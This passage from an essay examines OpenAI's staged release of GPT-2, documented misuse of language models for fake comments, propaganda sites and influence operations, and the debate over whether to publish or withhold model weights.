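The staged release was more successful as a precedent. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that it had not been very useful for GPT-2 because the model was too easy to reproduce, but that later projects would now see staged release as an option. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, praised the attempt to design a gradual process but questioned the fanfare. Clark said researchers would need many past examples of how to handle risky research if they ever built artificial general intelligence, and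 that OpenAI was trying to create some.

Shared norms developed mainly among companies. Shevlane points out that companies can require internal review before publication and employ lawyers and policy staff who worry about bad publicity. A university has much less power to stop its researchers from publishing. Coordination is also harder when progress comes in small steps, because people disagree about which step is dangerous. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 must be dangerous now that it had improved the WikiText-103 record by 0.8.

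The companies that waited often did so out of courtesy or concern for their reputation, without accepting OpenAI's view of the risk. Those reasons may be enough for a delay of a few months, but would probably be weaker if waiting meant losing a valuable product to a competitor. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI invited researchers and managers to a dinner to discuss whether companies should check for malicious uses before publishing, but the guests did not agree.

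Communication was poor on both sides. Neither the Grover group nor Salesforce contacted OpenAI's policy team before their first releases. The Brown students emailed the GPT-2 researchers for technical advice but got no reply. OpenAI had trouble finding out how far other groups had got because laboratories usually keep unpublished work private. Solaiman and colleagues recommended setting up channels for sharing such information.

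Clark discussed the decision again in 2024, after moving to Anthropic. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes him comparing such forecasts to stock market bets, where an investor may be right about what will happen but is unlikely to be right about when.

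## Misuse observed since 2019

People have since used language models for propaganda and fraud, as OpenAI feared when it withheld GPT-2, but the best-documented cases involve much stronger models.

### What OpenAI could see in 2019

Solaiman and colleagues divided possible misusers into three tiers by skill and resources:

1. people with little skill or money, who might act out of ideology or simple curiosity;
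2. people who can program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a spam tool;
3. "advanced persistent threats", a term from computer security for highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those that states sponsor.

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. It found talk about misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no working tools. The participants knew little about machine learning, and OpenAI thought press coverage had drawn them to the subject. The talk had declined by mid-May. Some people later discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had written code for it. Programmers had connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord, and a spammer could have used the same programs. By November OpenAI considered amateurs and small-scale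 programmers a less immediate threat than it had in February.

State-sponsored groups don't plan their campaigns on public forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but it said state-sponsored groups were the hardest to observe and left tracking them to governments and specialised companies. In November, OpenAI announced that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but added that it could not be aware of all threats.

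This limit matters a great deal. Let p be the probability, before any monitoring, that a certain kind of misuse is happening, and d the probability that monitoring would reveal it. If monitoring finds nothing, the probability of misuse becomes:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose that, before any monitoring, there is a 50% chance that a given group is misusing GPT-2. If monitoring would detect misuse by amateurs 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability that they are misusing it to 17%. If it would detect misuse by a state agency only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%. OpenAI's monitoring therefore provided fairly good evidence about amateurs but almost none about states.

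### A thousand comments on Idaho's health policy

Max Weiss, a 21-year-old Harvard undergraduate who wanted to warn the government, gave the clearest demonstration of harm with GPT-2 itself. He had learned how much advocacy groups value the periods when American agencies invite public comments on a proposal, and realised that a program could flood the agencies with comments, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020).

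The experiment, which Weiss describes in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, used the 124M model. Idaho wanted to change its rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Weiss downloaded 18,896 comments on similar plans in 17 other states, replaced the names of states, cities and governors with Idaho's, and fine-tuned the model on the result. The model generated 179,034 different comments. He read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant.

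Between 26 and 30 October 2019, a program on an old laptop submitted 1,001 comments to an agency's consultation, 55% of the 1,810 that the agency received. The website blocked the laptop's internet address after 897 comments, so the program's operator sent the rest through other addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt without further trouble. He had marked every comment with a tag, and he withdrew them all when the consultation closed.

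Weiss then asked people to tell the model's comments from human ones. To qualify, they had to classify at least five of six easy examples correctly, and 108 of 198 did. Each of the 108 then judged 20 comments drawn from a pool of 50 by the model and 50 by people. They were right 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing.

The judges saw the comments one at a time, whereas an agency can compare all of them. Two of the examples Weiss published open with the same sentence, about a waiver "which has problems as it is currently written". A search for repeated sentences might have exposed some of the generated comments, but real people who copy an advocacy group's template also repeat each other.

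Fake comments also predate GPT-2. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. Weiss cites an analysis that traced more than 21 million of them to simple programs that swapped words in a template. A single template sentence with eight slots and three options for each gives 3⁸ = 6,561 versions. Researchers could recognise these comments afterwards by their shared structure. GPT-2 could produce text without a fixed template, which is harder to trace. Even so, *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article, concludes that such comments were not yet a crisis for American regulators.

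### Machine-written tweets

In *TweepFake*, Fagni, Falchi and colleagues (2020) identified 23 Twitter bots that imitated 17 people, and collected 12,786 tweets from the bots and as many from the people. Ten of the bots used GPT-2 and supplied 3,711 tweets, nearly half of them from a single account. The other bots mostly used older methods, including tables of word pairs.

Fagni and colleagues found these bots by searching for accounts whose profiles or linked pages mentioned automatic text generation, so the search would have missed anyone who hid their use of a model. The bots were not disinformation campaigns, and the researchers knew of no case in which such tweets had been misused.

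The collection is better evidence of whether websites could have spotted a hidden campaign. The best of 13 detectors classified 89.6% of all tweets correctly, and the simplest about 80%. Nearly all were less accurate on GPT-2's tweets than on those from older methods. A tweet has at most 280 characters, or roughly 50 words, which is less than OpenAI's own detector needed for reliable results.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

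In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that DC Weekly, a website made to look like an American news site, with fictional journalists, belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site had begun using OpenAI's GPT-3 in September 2023, so *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) could compare a real campaign before and after it adopted the model.

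Until 20 September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles word for word, mainly from the American site *The Gateway Pundit* and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then used the model to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake. One was an explanation that the article took a critical and cynical tone towards American support for Ukraine. Others contained importance scores for source articles, which probably helped the operators choose what to rewrite.

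Wack and colleagues examined 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. The site's daily output after the switch was 2.4 times that of its busier period before. They left out the two slow months just before the switch; including them would have made the increase look larger. Their measure of topic variety also rose by about 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45, though they describe this as almost a doubling.

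To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. People who read an article of either kind agreed more with its main claim than people who had not read it. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible after reading either kind.

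AI gave DC Weekly's operators far more material to choose from, because the model could give a neutral article the desired slant or translate one from Russian. Before the switch to AI, the site had copied from a few partisan sites, which Wack and colleagues point out published a limited number of articles on a limited range of subjects. This would explain why AI raised output even though copying an article already took almost no effort. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed at the same time. Hamas attacked Israel less than three weeks after the switch, which gave any news site more to publish.

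The study did not measure how many people read the rewritten articles. DC Weekly's most successful story was an invented claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues think the routine articles served mainly to make the site look genuine when it published such stories.

### How far AI-assisted campaigns have spread

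In 2024, OpenAI began publishing reports on covert campaigns that used its models. It rates their impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A score of 1 means the activity stayed on one platform and reached nobody outside the campaign's own circle. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covered campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. None scored above 2 (Dark Reading, *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, 2024).

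Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters at the time that AI helped such campaigns write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution (LAist). For example, OpenAI (2025) reported that the X account of an outlet called Newstop Africa had 172 followers and that none of its posts had more than four retweets.

The campaigns that OpenAI reported in 2026 varied much more:

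| Campaign | Reported in 2026 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese accounts attacking OpenAI and American data centres | June | 1 |
| Russian promotion of a fake research institute | August | 3, low end |
| Iranian articles under false names | October | 4 |
| Comments by the same Iranian operators | October | 2 |
| Russian front organisation in Latin America | October | 5 |

OpenAI found no evidence that the Chinese campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the August case. The institute in that case claimed a partnership with UNICEF, which UNICEF denied. Most posts about the institute still got few views, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

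OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes the two campaigns that spread furthest. In one, Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States, and to write to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, and one of them had almost 2 million Facebook followers, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few views or replies.

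The Russian operators ran an organization called the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what it published was the employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. But they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

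In one of these reports, the operators said they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded. OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. It still rated the campaign 5, its highest rating so far, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

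All these ratings come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that it catches misuse early. OpenAI can also observe only its own service, so it cannot ban people who run a model on their own computers, as anyone can with GPT-2.

### Phishing and other fraud

Criminals also use language models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that sought help with phishing and malware, and asked ChatGPT how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a section on romance scams, in which a scammer pretends to be in love with the victim.

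These cases confirm that OpenAI was right to expect this kind of use. They do not show what share of phishing, spam or fake reviews is now machine-written, or whether victims lose more money than they would have otherwise. Spam and fake reviews are especially likely to be missing from these reports, because a small public model is good enough to write them, as Adelani and colleagues showed for reviews.

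### Was the fear wrong, early or about the wrong obstacle?

Nobody found a malicious campaign that used GPT-2, even after anyone could download the full model, which suggests that few people tried or that they went unnoticed. Weiss's study is evidence that the model could do harm. He used the smallest version to generate more than half of the comments in a government consultation, and someone with worse intentions could have done the same without tagging them. The net neutrality comments support the sceptics better than the lack of known campaigns does, since they show that cruder tools could already do much of the damage.

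Others might say that OpenAI was right but early. The switch at DC Weekly closely matches what OpenAI had feared, but it came four and a half years after the announcement, rather than the one or two that Jack Clark had expected. An investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, also told Axios for *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer influence campaigns. The rise in OpenAI's ratings, from 2 at most in May 2024 to 5 in October 2026, is weaker evidence because the campaign that scored 5 relied more on a front organisation and human researchers than on generated text.

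A third possibility is that writing was never the main obstacle, because an audience and a credible name are harder to get than text. The Iranian campaign is good evidence for this, because the same operators used the same model for articles and comments, yet the articles that editors accepted scored 4 and the comments scored 2. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI saw the same pattern across 30 campaigns. Those that got into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

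*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's campaign during the 2016 American election had a staff of 400 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, through 470 pages, accounts and groups. That is about two and a half items per person per week, many as short as a tweet, so writing was probably a small part of the work. A language model could have replaced some of the writers, but the campaign would still have had to build the following through which it reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook.

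However, the quality of a text can affect how many people see it. Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranian operators write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Good writing gained them an audience because an editor had to approve it first. Some other kinds of misuse do not need to attract an audience. An American agency has to consider every relevant comment, a phishing message goes straight to its victim, and a fake review appears beside the product. In these cases the effort of writing is a more important obstacle, and Weiss showed that a small model had already removed most of it by 2019. The difficulty of finding an audience therefore explains the modest results of most political campaigns, but it limits fraud and fake comments less.

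### Whether withholding prevented misuse

The lack of observed misuse in 2019 does not show that withholding the full GPT-2 model worked. The 124M model was public throughout, and from August, when the Brown University students released theirs, people could also download models about as large as the full GPT-2. OpenAI saw no misuse of those models either. If withholding the full model had been preventing widespread misuse, some of that misuse should have appeared after other groups released similar models or after OpenAI released its own in November.

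Withholding the full model may still have prevented some misuse, though there would be no evidence of it. The forum users who discussed misusing GPT-2 lost interest by mid-May, when the best model they could download was still a small one. A few might have tried to misuse the full model if it had been available in February. But OpenAI thought press coverage had drawn their interest, and much of that coverage was about its decision to withhold the model.

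## The arguments for openness and for withholding

OpenAI's decision to keep the weights private divided AI researchers within a day. Most critics agreed that machine-written text could do harm, but disagreed with OpenAI about whether withholding the weights would prevent any of it and how much it would disadvantage everyone else.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* on 15 February 2019. He reported that language researchers were largely hostile to the decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2, while every layperson he had spoken to was stunned by the model. He had not yet seen a good case for releasing it, because few critics had engaged with what OpenAI's staff had written. Their work included a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, led by Miles Brundage, which advised researchers to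 let the risk of misuse influence their priorities and to borrow methods from computer security.

### Whether delay gives people time to prepare

Clark and Brundage argued that withholding the model would give people some time to prepare before others built an equivalent. Howard agreed that this time was valuable. Researchers had been warning about such models for a while, but people rarely take a warning seriously until they see a demonstration. He compared an immediate release to a zero-day attack, in which hackers exploit a flaw before anyone can fix it.

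Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, thought the delay would achieve nothing. On his blog *Approximately Correct* (2019), he called GPT-2 good but ordinary work that any of tens of equally strong laboratories might have produced within a month or two. A reader pointed out that OpenAI expected to be copied and only wanted to gain a little time. Lipton replied that OpenAI had tried to address the objection but had not answered it convincingly.

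Lipton's forecast was too short because he estimated how soon others could build a model comparable to GPT-2, not how soon someone would publish one. More than five groups had reproduced GPT-2 by August, but nobody published a comparable model for 27 weeks.

Aaron Gokaslan, who co-published that comparable model, thought OpenAI was waiting too long. He told Shevlane and Dafoe, for *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), that delays in computer security often last only about a month. But a software company can use that month to write and distribute a fix, and the EFF objected that fake text has no manufacturer to fix it. There was therefore no obvious point at which to end a delay, whether after one month or the nine that OpenAI took.

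Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, opposed OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model but accepted a short delay. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), he asked OpenAI to commit to a release date. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in the same magazine with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He did not believe that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem during a fixed delay. If he had, he would probably have supported one.

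The case for delay is sound if the delay is short and people use the time. Researchers did use GPT-2's nine-month delay, though much of their work needed only the small public model. If OpenAI had set a fixed release date and given reasons for any extension, it would have kept most of the benefit and everyone else would have known what to expect.

### Why it matters that weights cannot be recalled

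A company that runs a model as a service can block a user or switch the model off. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that a company that has published the weights can ask websites to stop distributing them, but cannot delete the copies people already have. A developer can therefore correct a mistaken delay by publishing the weights later, but it cannot undo a mistaken release.

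This favours waiting when the danger is uncertain, but only up to a point. Let p be the probability that a model is seriously harmful, and q the probability that waiting would reveal this before anyone else published an equivalent. Let H be the harm that withholding would then prevent, and c the cost of the delay to legitimate users. Waiting is worthwhile on these grounds if:

p × q × H > c

If p is 5% and q is 20%, the harm would have to be more than 100 times the cost of the delay.

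For GPT-2, q was probably low, because other groups were close behind and OpenAI could learn little about real misuse of a model that few people had. Released weights cannot be recalled, but this was no longer much of a reason for OpenAI to withhold its own once a comparable model was public in August.

Packt Hub reports that AI Village, a group of security researchers, thought truly dangerous AI should be locked up, but only after people had verified the threat and its extent. That requirement would not work for a danger that appears only after release, because the evidence would come too late. It is a better objection to the way OpenAI announced the model, since a developer can test particular misuses before warning the public about them.

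### Practising while the stakes are low

OpenAI expected that AI researchers would eventually need rules on publication. Zelikman called GPT-2 a good toy example because its release would have real but limited effects. He thought researchers should discuss what to publish before a far more dangerous system arrived.

Withholding a fairly harmless model for practice can also do damage. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) warn that restricting research can cause confusion or panic by making an advance look more threatening than it is. People who have heard one false alarm may also ignore the next warning. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that people have good reason to develop procedures now if they expect much more capable and dangerous systems soon, but little reason otherwise.

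OpenAI correctly forecast that far more capable systems would follow. Later developers could copy its practice of delaying release, but OpenAI had given them no test for deciding when to end the delay.

### Who could check and use the model

Openness also lets researchers check each other's claims. Zhang expected people to believe OpenAI's results because of its reputation, but OpenAI had earned that reputation through earlier open work. If other laboratories stopped publishing their models too, nobody could tell which of their claims were true.

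The public 124M model partly met this objection, since anyone could test whether the method worked at a small scale. But outsiders could not check the 1.5B model's results until November unless OpenAI gave them access. Even then, OpenAI kept most of WebText private. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some research needs the training data as well as the weights. Carlini and colleagues, for example, needed OpenAI's help to confirm which passages GPT-2 had memorised. *Who gets to understand AI*, from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a more recent case in which researchers used the training data and intermediate versions of the institute's Olmo 3 model to show that paraphrased test questions can make progress look greater than it is.

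Withholding the weights also shut out people with little money. Howard expected that only organisations able to spend about $100,000 could use a model of this size. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, said he was sad to think of the applications that hobbyists could have built, though he considered the decision responsible.

A developer can reply that outsiders may study its model through a controlled service. This is enough for research that only involves sending prompts. But *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that most studies that fine-tuned or examined models needed the weights. A developer can also close the service. When OpenAI announced in March 2023 that it would discontinue its programming model Codex, nearly a hundred papers had used the model, according to the European Open Source AI Index.

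The drawbacks of withholding GPT-2 lasted nine months and shrank with each release. They are a much stronger objection when a developer never publishes its weights.

### Whether defenders need the model

Zellers and his colleagues published Grover's code and detectors because they believed openness would help defenders more than attackers. They argued that attackers would easily build their own models, that people need to understand an attack to prepare for it, and that secrecy is a weak defence. Shevlane and Dafoe trace all three claims to earlier debates about software flaws.

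Richard Socher of Salesforce also argued for openness, but his reasons changed. He first criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2 because he thought such models were not dangerous. When Salesforce released CTRL, he said such models posed dangers and that researchers therefore needed access to them.

Defenders could build a detector for ordinary GPT-2 text from published samples alone. But attackers might fine-tune the model or change the sampling method, and defenders needed the weights to test these changes themselves. Academics needed the weights most, since a company like Facebook could train its own model.

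Publishing a detector can also help attackers, who could use it to discard the generated articles it flags. When the Grover team filtered its model's articles this way, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

Zhang hoped that public awareness would be a better defence. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about a bomb does not protect people from it, but people who know how easy it is to alter a photograph are harder to fool. Stalin had his enemies erased from photographs when few people knew this was possible. Zhang expected readers to become similarly sceptical of machine-written text.

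Zelikman replied that text is different because people rely on language for almost everything they tell each other. He was especially worried about astroturfing, or faking popular support, because readers who know that some comments are fake still cannot tell which. He also saw problems with potential remedies. Verifying every user's identity would end anonymity, and listening only to trusted people would make open forums impossible. Requiring longer posts would help only until models improved.

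Weiss's experiment in Idaho supports Zelikman's argument. An agency that knows about text generators still has to consider every relevant comment. General scepticism can also make people doubt true reports.

Zhang had also judged GPT-2's output too harshly. He argued that none of the published samples was good enough for direct misuse, and noted that the unicorns in OpenAI's sample seem to have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. Alec Radford then told Zhang that he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. Zhang added a correction saying that the unselected samples were much closer in quality to the hand-picked ones than he had thought.

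### Attackers who could build their own

Howard estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost about $50,000, or perhaps double that with trial and error. OpenAI had trained GPT-2's predecessor for a month on eight graphics processors, so a model with ten times the parameters would need about 80 for a month. That meant renting ten servers at roughly $5,300 each. OpenAI's GPT-2 training run cost about $43,000, close to the $50,000 estimate.

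A foreign government could easily pay this cost, and Howard thought a government was the most likely serious attacker. Withholding the weights would therefore hinder small groups that wanted to study or resist disinformation, but it would not stop a government. Zelikman found this worrying too, and concluded that laws would have to restrict how companies and governments use such models.

Shevlane and Dafoe reply that a decision about publication should consider all potential attackers, many of whom have much less money and skill than a state. They also reject the argument that publication does no harm if somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because if every laboratory reasoned this way, they would all publish. They argue that researchers should instead choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow.

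This reply is convincing for fraud, where small groups can do a lot of damage. It is weaker for election campaigns, where the main concern was well-funded states.

### Publicity and imitation

Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also led research at NVIDIA, accused OpenAI of using GPT-2's supposed danger as clickbait. Lipton, who reports the exchange, thought both sides might be partly right, because OpenAI's staff could have been genuinely worried but the company had a history of seeking wide attention for immature work. Lipton also blamed news outlets, which need a constant supply of stories and rely on the blogs of famous laboratories for them.

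In judging OpenAI's decision, the effects of the publicity matter more than the company's motives, since a company can give a correct warning for selfish reasons. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "attention hazard" for research that draws attention to a harmful idea. OpenAI saw some of this when press coverage apparently led forum users to discuss misusing GPT-2. But staying silent also has a drawback, because companies may not build defences until the public is worried. *How Should We Manage AI threats?*, an essay published by DeepLearning.AI, describes the same dilemma. Its writer once decided not to publicise a threat from machine-generated fake text, and years later still did not know whether that was right.

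Withholding a model may also encourage others to copy it. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) suspected that fewer people would have reproduced GPT-2 if OpenAI had released it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related argument about competition rather than safety in a 2022 email to its board, which Willison (2026) quotes. Altman wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 before a competitor did, partly because he thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models.

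Withholding GPT-2 seems to have led academics to build more copies but made some companies more cautious. The Grover group and the Brown students built their own models partly because they could not get OpenAI's, while Hugging Face and AI21 Labs held theirs back.

### Clark's second thoughts

In his 2024 newsletter, Clark accepted several of the criticisms. He wrote that all the misuses on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better models and with less effect so far than he had expected. The most disruptive use was probably producing low-grade content to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed.

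Clark thought OpenAI had gone wrong partly by imagining an attacker as skilled and well funded as itself. Few such groups exist, and misuse became common only when simple interfaces made the technology easy to use. He also thought OpenAI had done too few experiments. Its comparison of machine-written news with real articles proved helpful, but OpenAI had no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.

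Clark mainly objected to using imagined future risks to justify present policy. He argued that experts predict the scale and severity of a danger as poorly as its timing, that a law based on such a forecast restricts people immediately, and that governments rarely give up powers. He had therefore become wary of requiring licences to develop AI and of making large open models harder to release. He still wanted governments to monitor AI's capabilities and effects, as OpenAI had recommended in 2019, because this would be useful whichever forecast proved right.

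Clark also argued that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. By his deliberately cautious figures, the cost of training GPT-2 fell from $100,000 to $500 over that period. This is a good argument against keeping such a model secret permanently, but not against a delay of a few months. At a steady rate, the cost would have fallen by a factor of about 2.9 per year, so it would only have roughly halved during the nine months of the staged release.

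Clark's warning about government power applies more to laws than to a company's decision about its own model, because a company can end a delay whenever it likes, while a law may stay in force after the forecast behind it no longer holds. He wrote that significant action might be necessary if models kept improving as he expected, so he did not reject regulation altogether.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

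Shevlane and Dafoe developed a general method for comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. For both groups, they consider whether people would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether those people could use it. For defenders, they also consider how many people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to implement.

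Attackers benefit most if they are capable enough to use a publication but not capable enough to do the work themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". A rough formula captures the idea. If a is the probability that an attacker could use what a laboratory publishes, and d the probability that the attacker would soon have had the same ability anyway, the gain from publication is:

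a × (1 − d)

The figures below are invented to show how this might work for the weights of a model like GPT-2.

| Attacker | Could use the weights (a) | Would soon have had the ability anyway (d) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who cannot program | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Small fraud group with a programmer | 80% | 10% | 72% |
| State agency | 100% | 90% | 10% |

Who benefits from a release depends on what the laboratory publishes. A new scientific idea mainly helps skilled groups that had not thought of it. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could write it themselves from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford to train the model.

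The comparison with computer security is misleading because software is unusually easy to repair. Physical locks are a better comparison for some kinds of AI misuse. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

Social habits can be even harder to change. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody would want to give up. For such reasons, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and will do so more often than publishing computer security research.

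This conclusion covers only misuse. It leaves out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and economic growth, which could outweigh an increase in misuse. A laboratory could therefore accept the conclusion and still decide to publish.

### More choices than open or closed

Ovadya and Whittlestone separate a release into three decisions:

- what to publish, from a general description to code, training data, weights or a finished product;
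- when to publish it, whether immediately, on a fixed date, after regular reviews, or once another group has released something similar;
- who gets it, whether everyone, people who apply, or researchers who have passed a security check.

Restrictions often fail because two harmless pieces of research may be dangerous in combination, and one laboratory may publish what others have agreed to withhold. Even so, slowing the spread of a tool can help, because it is much harder to control once it is easy to use and has proved profitable. A lack of misuse so far is therefore weak evidence that a technology is safe, since misuse may begin only when someone turns it into a convenient product.

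Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's report on the release, later moved to Hugging Face and proposed a scale of openness. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels:

1. fully closed, where nobody outside the developer has access;
2. staged release;
3. hosted access, usually through a website where people can enter prompts;
4. access through a programming interface, which may also allow fine-tuning;
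5. downloadable weights;
6. fully open, with the training data and other components also public.

More openness makes independent research easier but misuse harder to control, while more control concentrates power in the few companies that can build large models. Levels 3 and 4 are forms of structured access, which lets people use a model without having its weights. The developer can then monitor use, but it also decides what research is possible.

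GPT-2 shows a weakness of ranking releases on a single scale. Solaiman places its original release at level 2 and says it might now belong at level 5. But the 124M model was downloadable from the first day, while only selected partners had access to the 1.5B model. Level 2, staged release, describes timing, whereas the other levels describe access, so Ovadya and Whittlestone's three decisions fit this case better.

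Solaiman also found that developers restricted access to language models more often after GPT-2's staged release. OpenAI's example may not have been the cause, since later models were more capable and more commercially valuable. Staged access can also fail, as it did when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered access through a hosted service.

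A neutral board for staged releases could make some of these decisions instead of developers. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggested that outside bodies might manage shared release practices, which could reduce misuse without giving a few laboratories more power. They also wanted better ways to vet researchers than the Google searches Zellers had used. For GPT-2, such a board could have set the release dates, chosen the research partners and stated in advance what evidence would justify a longer delay. It would also have removed the suspicion that OpenAI was acting for publicity.

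Leahy, the Brown students and Salesforce could all have ignored a board unless a law, a funder or a computing provider required them to cooperate. The board would also have needed experts whom both companies and academics trusted. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that there was no standards body or obvious organiser for these discussions.

### The marginal risk of GPT-2 for fake news

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating the marginal risk of publishing a model's weights. They examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not covered every step. Applied to fake political news and the release of the 1.5B model in November 2019, the steps give the following results:

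1. **Identify the threat.** A campaign uses GPT-2 to write false stories and spreads them through websites and social media. The attacker could be a small group with one programmer or a state agency with its own staff.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** People already wrote fake news by hand, and Russia's 2016 campaign employed hundreds of them. The 774M model and OpenGPT-2 were also public by then.
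3. **Describe the existing defences.** Websites could remove networks of fake accounts whether a person or a program had written the posts. Journalists could check widely shared claims.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Readers found stories from the 1.5B model only slightly more credible than those from the 774M model. Nobody had measured how much money the larger model would save a campaign or how many more readers it would reach.
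5. **Consider new defences.** OpenAI's detector was too unreliable to use alone, but websites could combine it with evidence about how accounts behaved.
6. **State the uncertainties.** OpenAI could barely observe state campaigns. The credibility surveys also could not show what would happen if readers met such stories every day.

The marginal risk of the November release was therefore probably low. Releasing the same model in February would have carried a higher marginal risk, because only the 124M version of GPT-2 was public then, but there was also less evidence for estimating that risk.

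The measured increase in credibility depends heavily on which model is used for comparison. The average credibility score rose by 0.65 from the 355M model to the 774M model and by another 0.19 to the 1.5B model, a total of 0.84. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one can approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one. Someone judging a staged release should also compare each model with what was available before the first stage.

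Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh risks against benefits. It also misses dangers nobody has thought of. A 2019 analysis of fake news, for example, would not have covered the production of low-grade commercial content, which Clark later considered the most disruptive use.

### How the source of a model's ability changes the decision

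Withholding the weights works best when the cost of computing is the main obstacle to reproducing a model, because it delays people who cannot afford to train one themselves. The delay ends when prices fall or someone else pays for the computing, as Google did for Leahy and the Brown students.

If a model's ability comes mainly from a method of choosing text, a paper describing that method may reveal much of what the developer wants to protect. The Brown students were able to build OpenWebText from the GPT-2 paper's short description of the 3-karma rule. OpenAI could have kept the rule secret, but then other researchers could not have judged what the model had learned from. Even an announcement without a method shows that the problem can be solved, which Howard argued is often the most important step in developing a technology.

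An attacker with one narrow purpose may need only a small public model and suitable fine-tuning text, as Weiss's comments and the fake Amazon and Yelp reviews showed. OpenAI controlled none of that text. To prevent such uses, it would have had to withhold the 124M model too, even though models about as large or larger, Google's BERT and OpenAI's own GPT, were already public.

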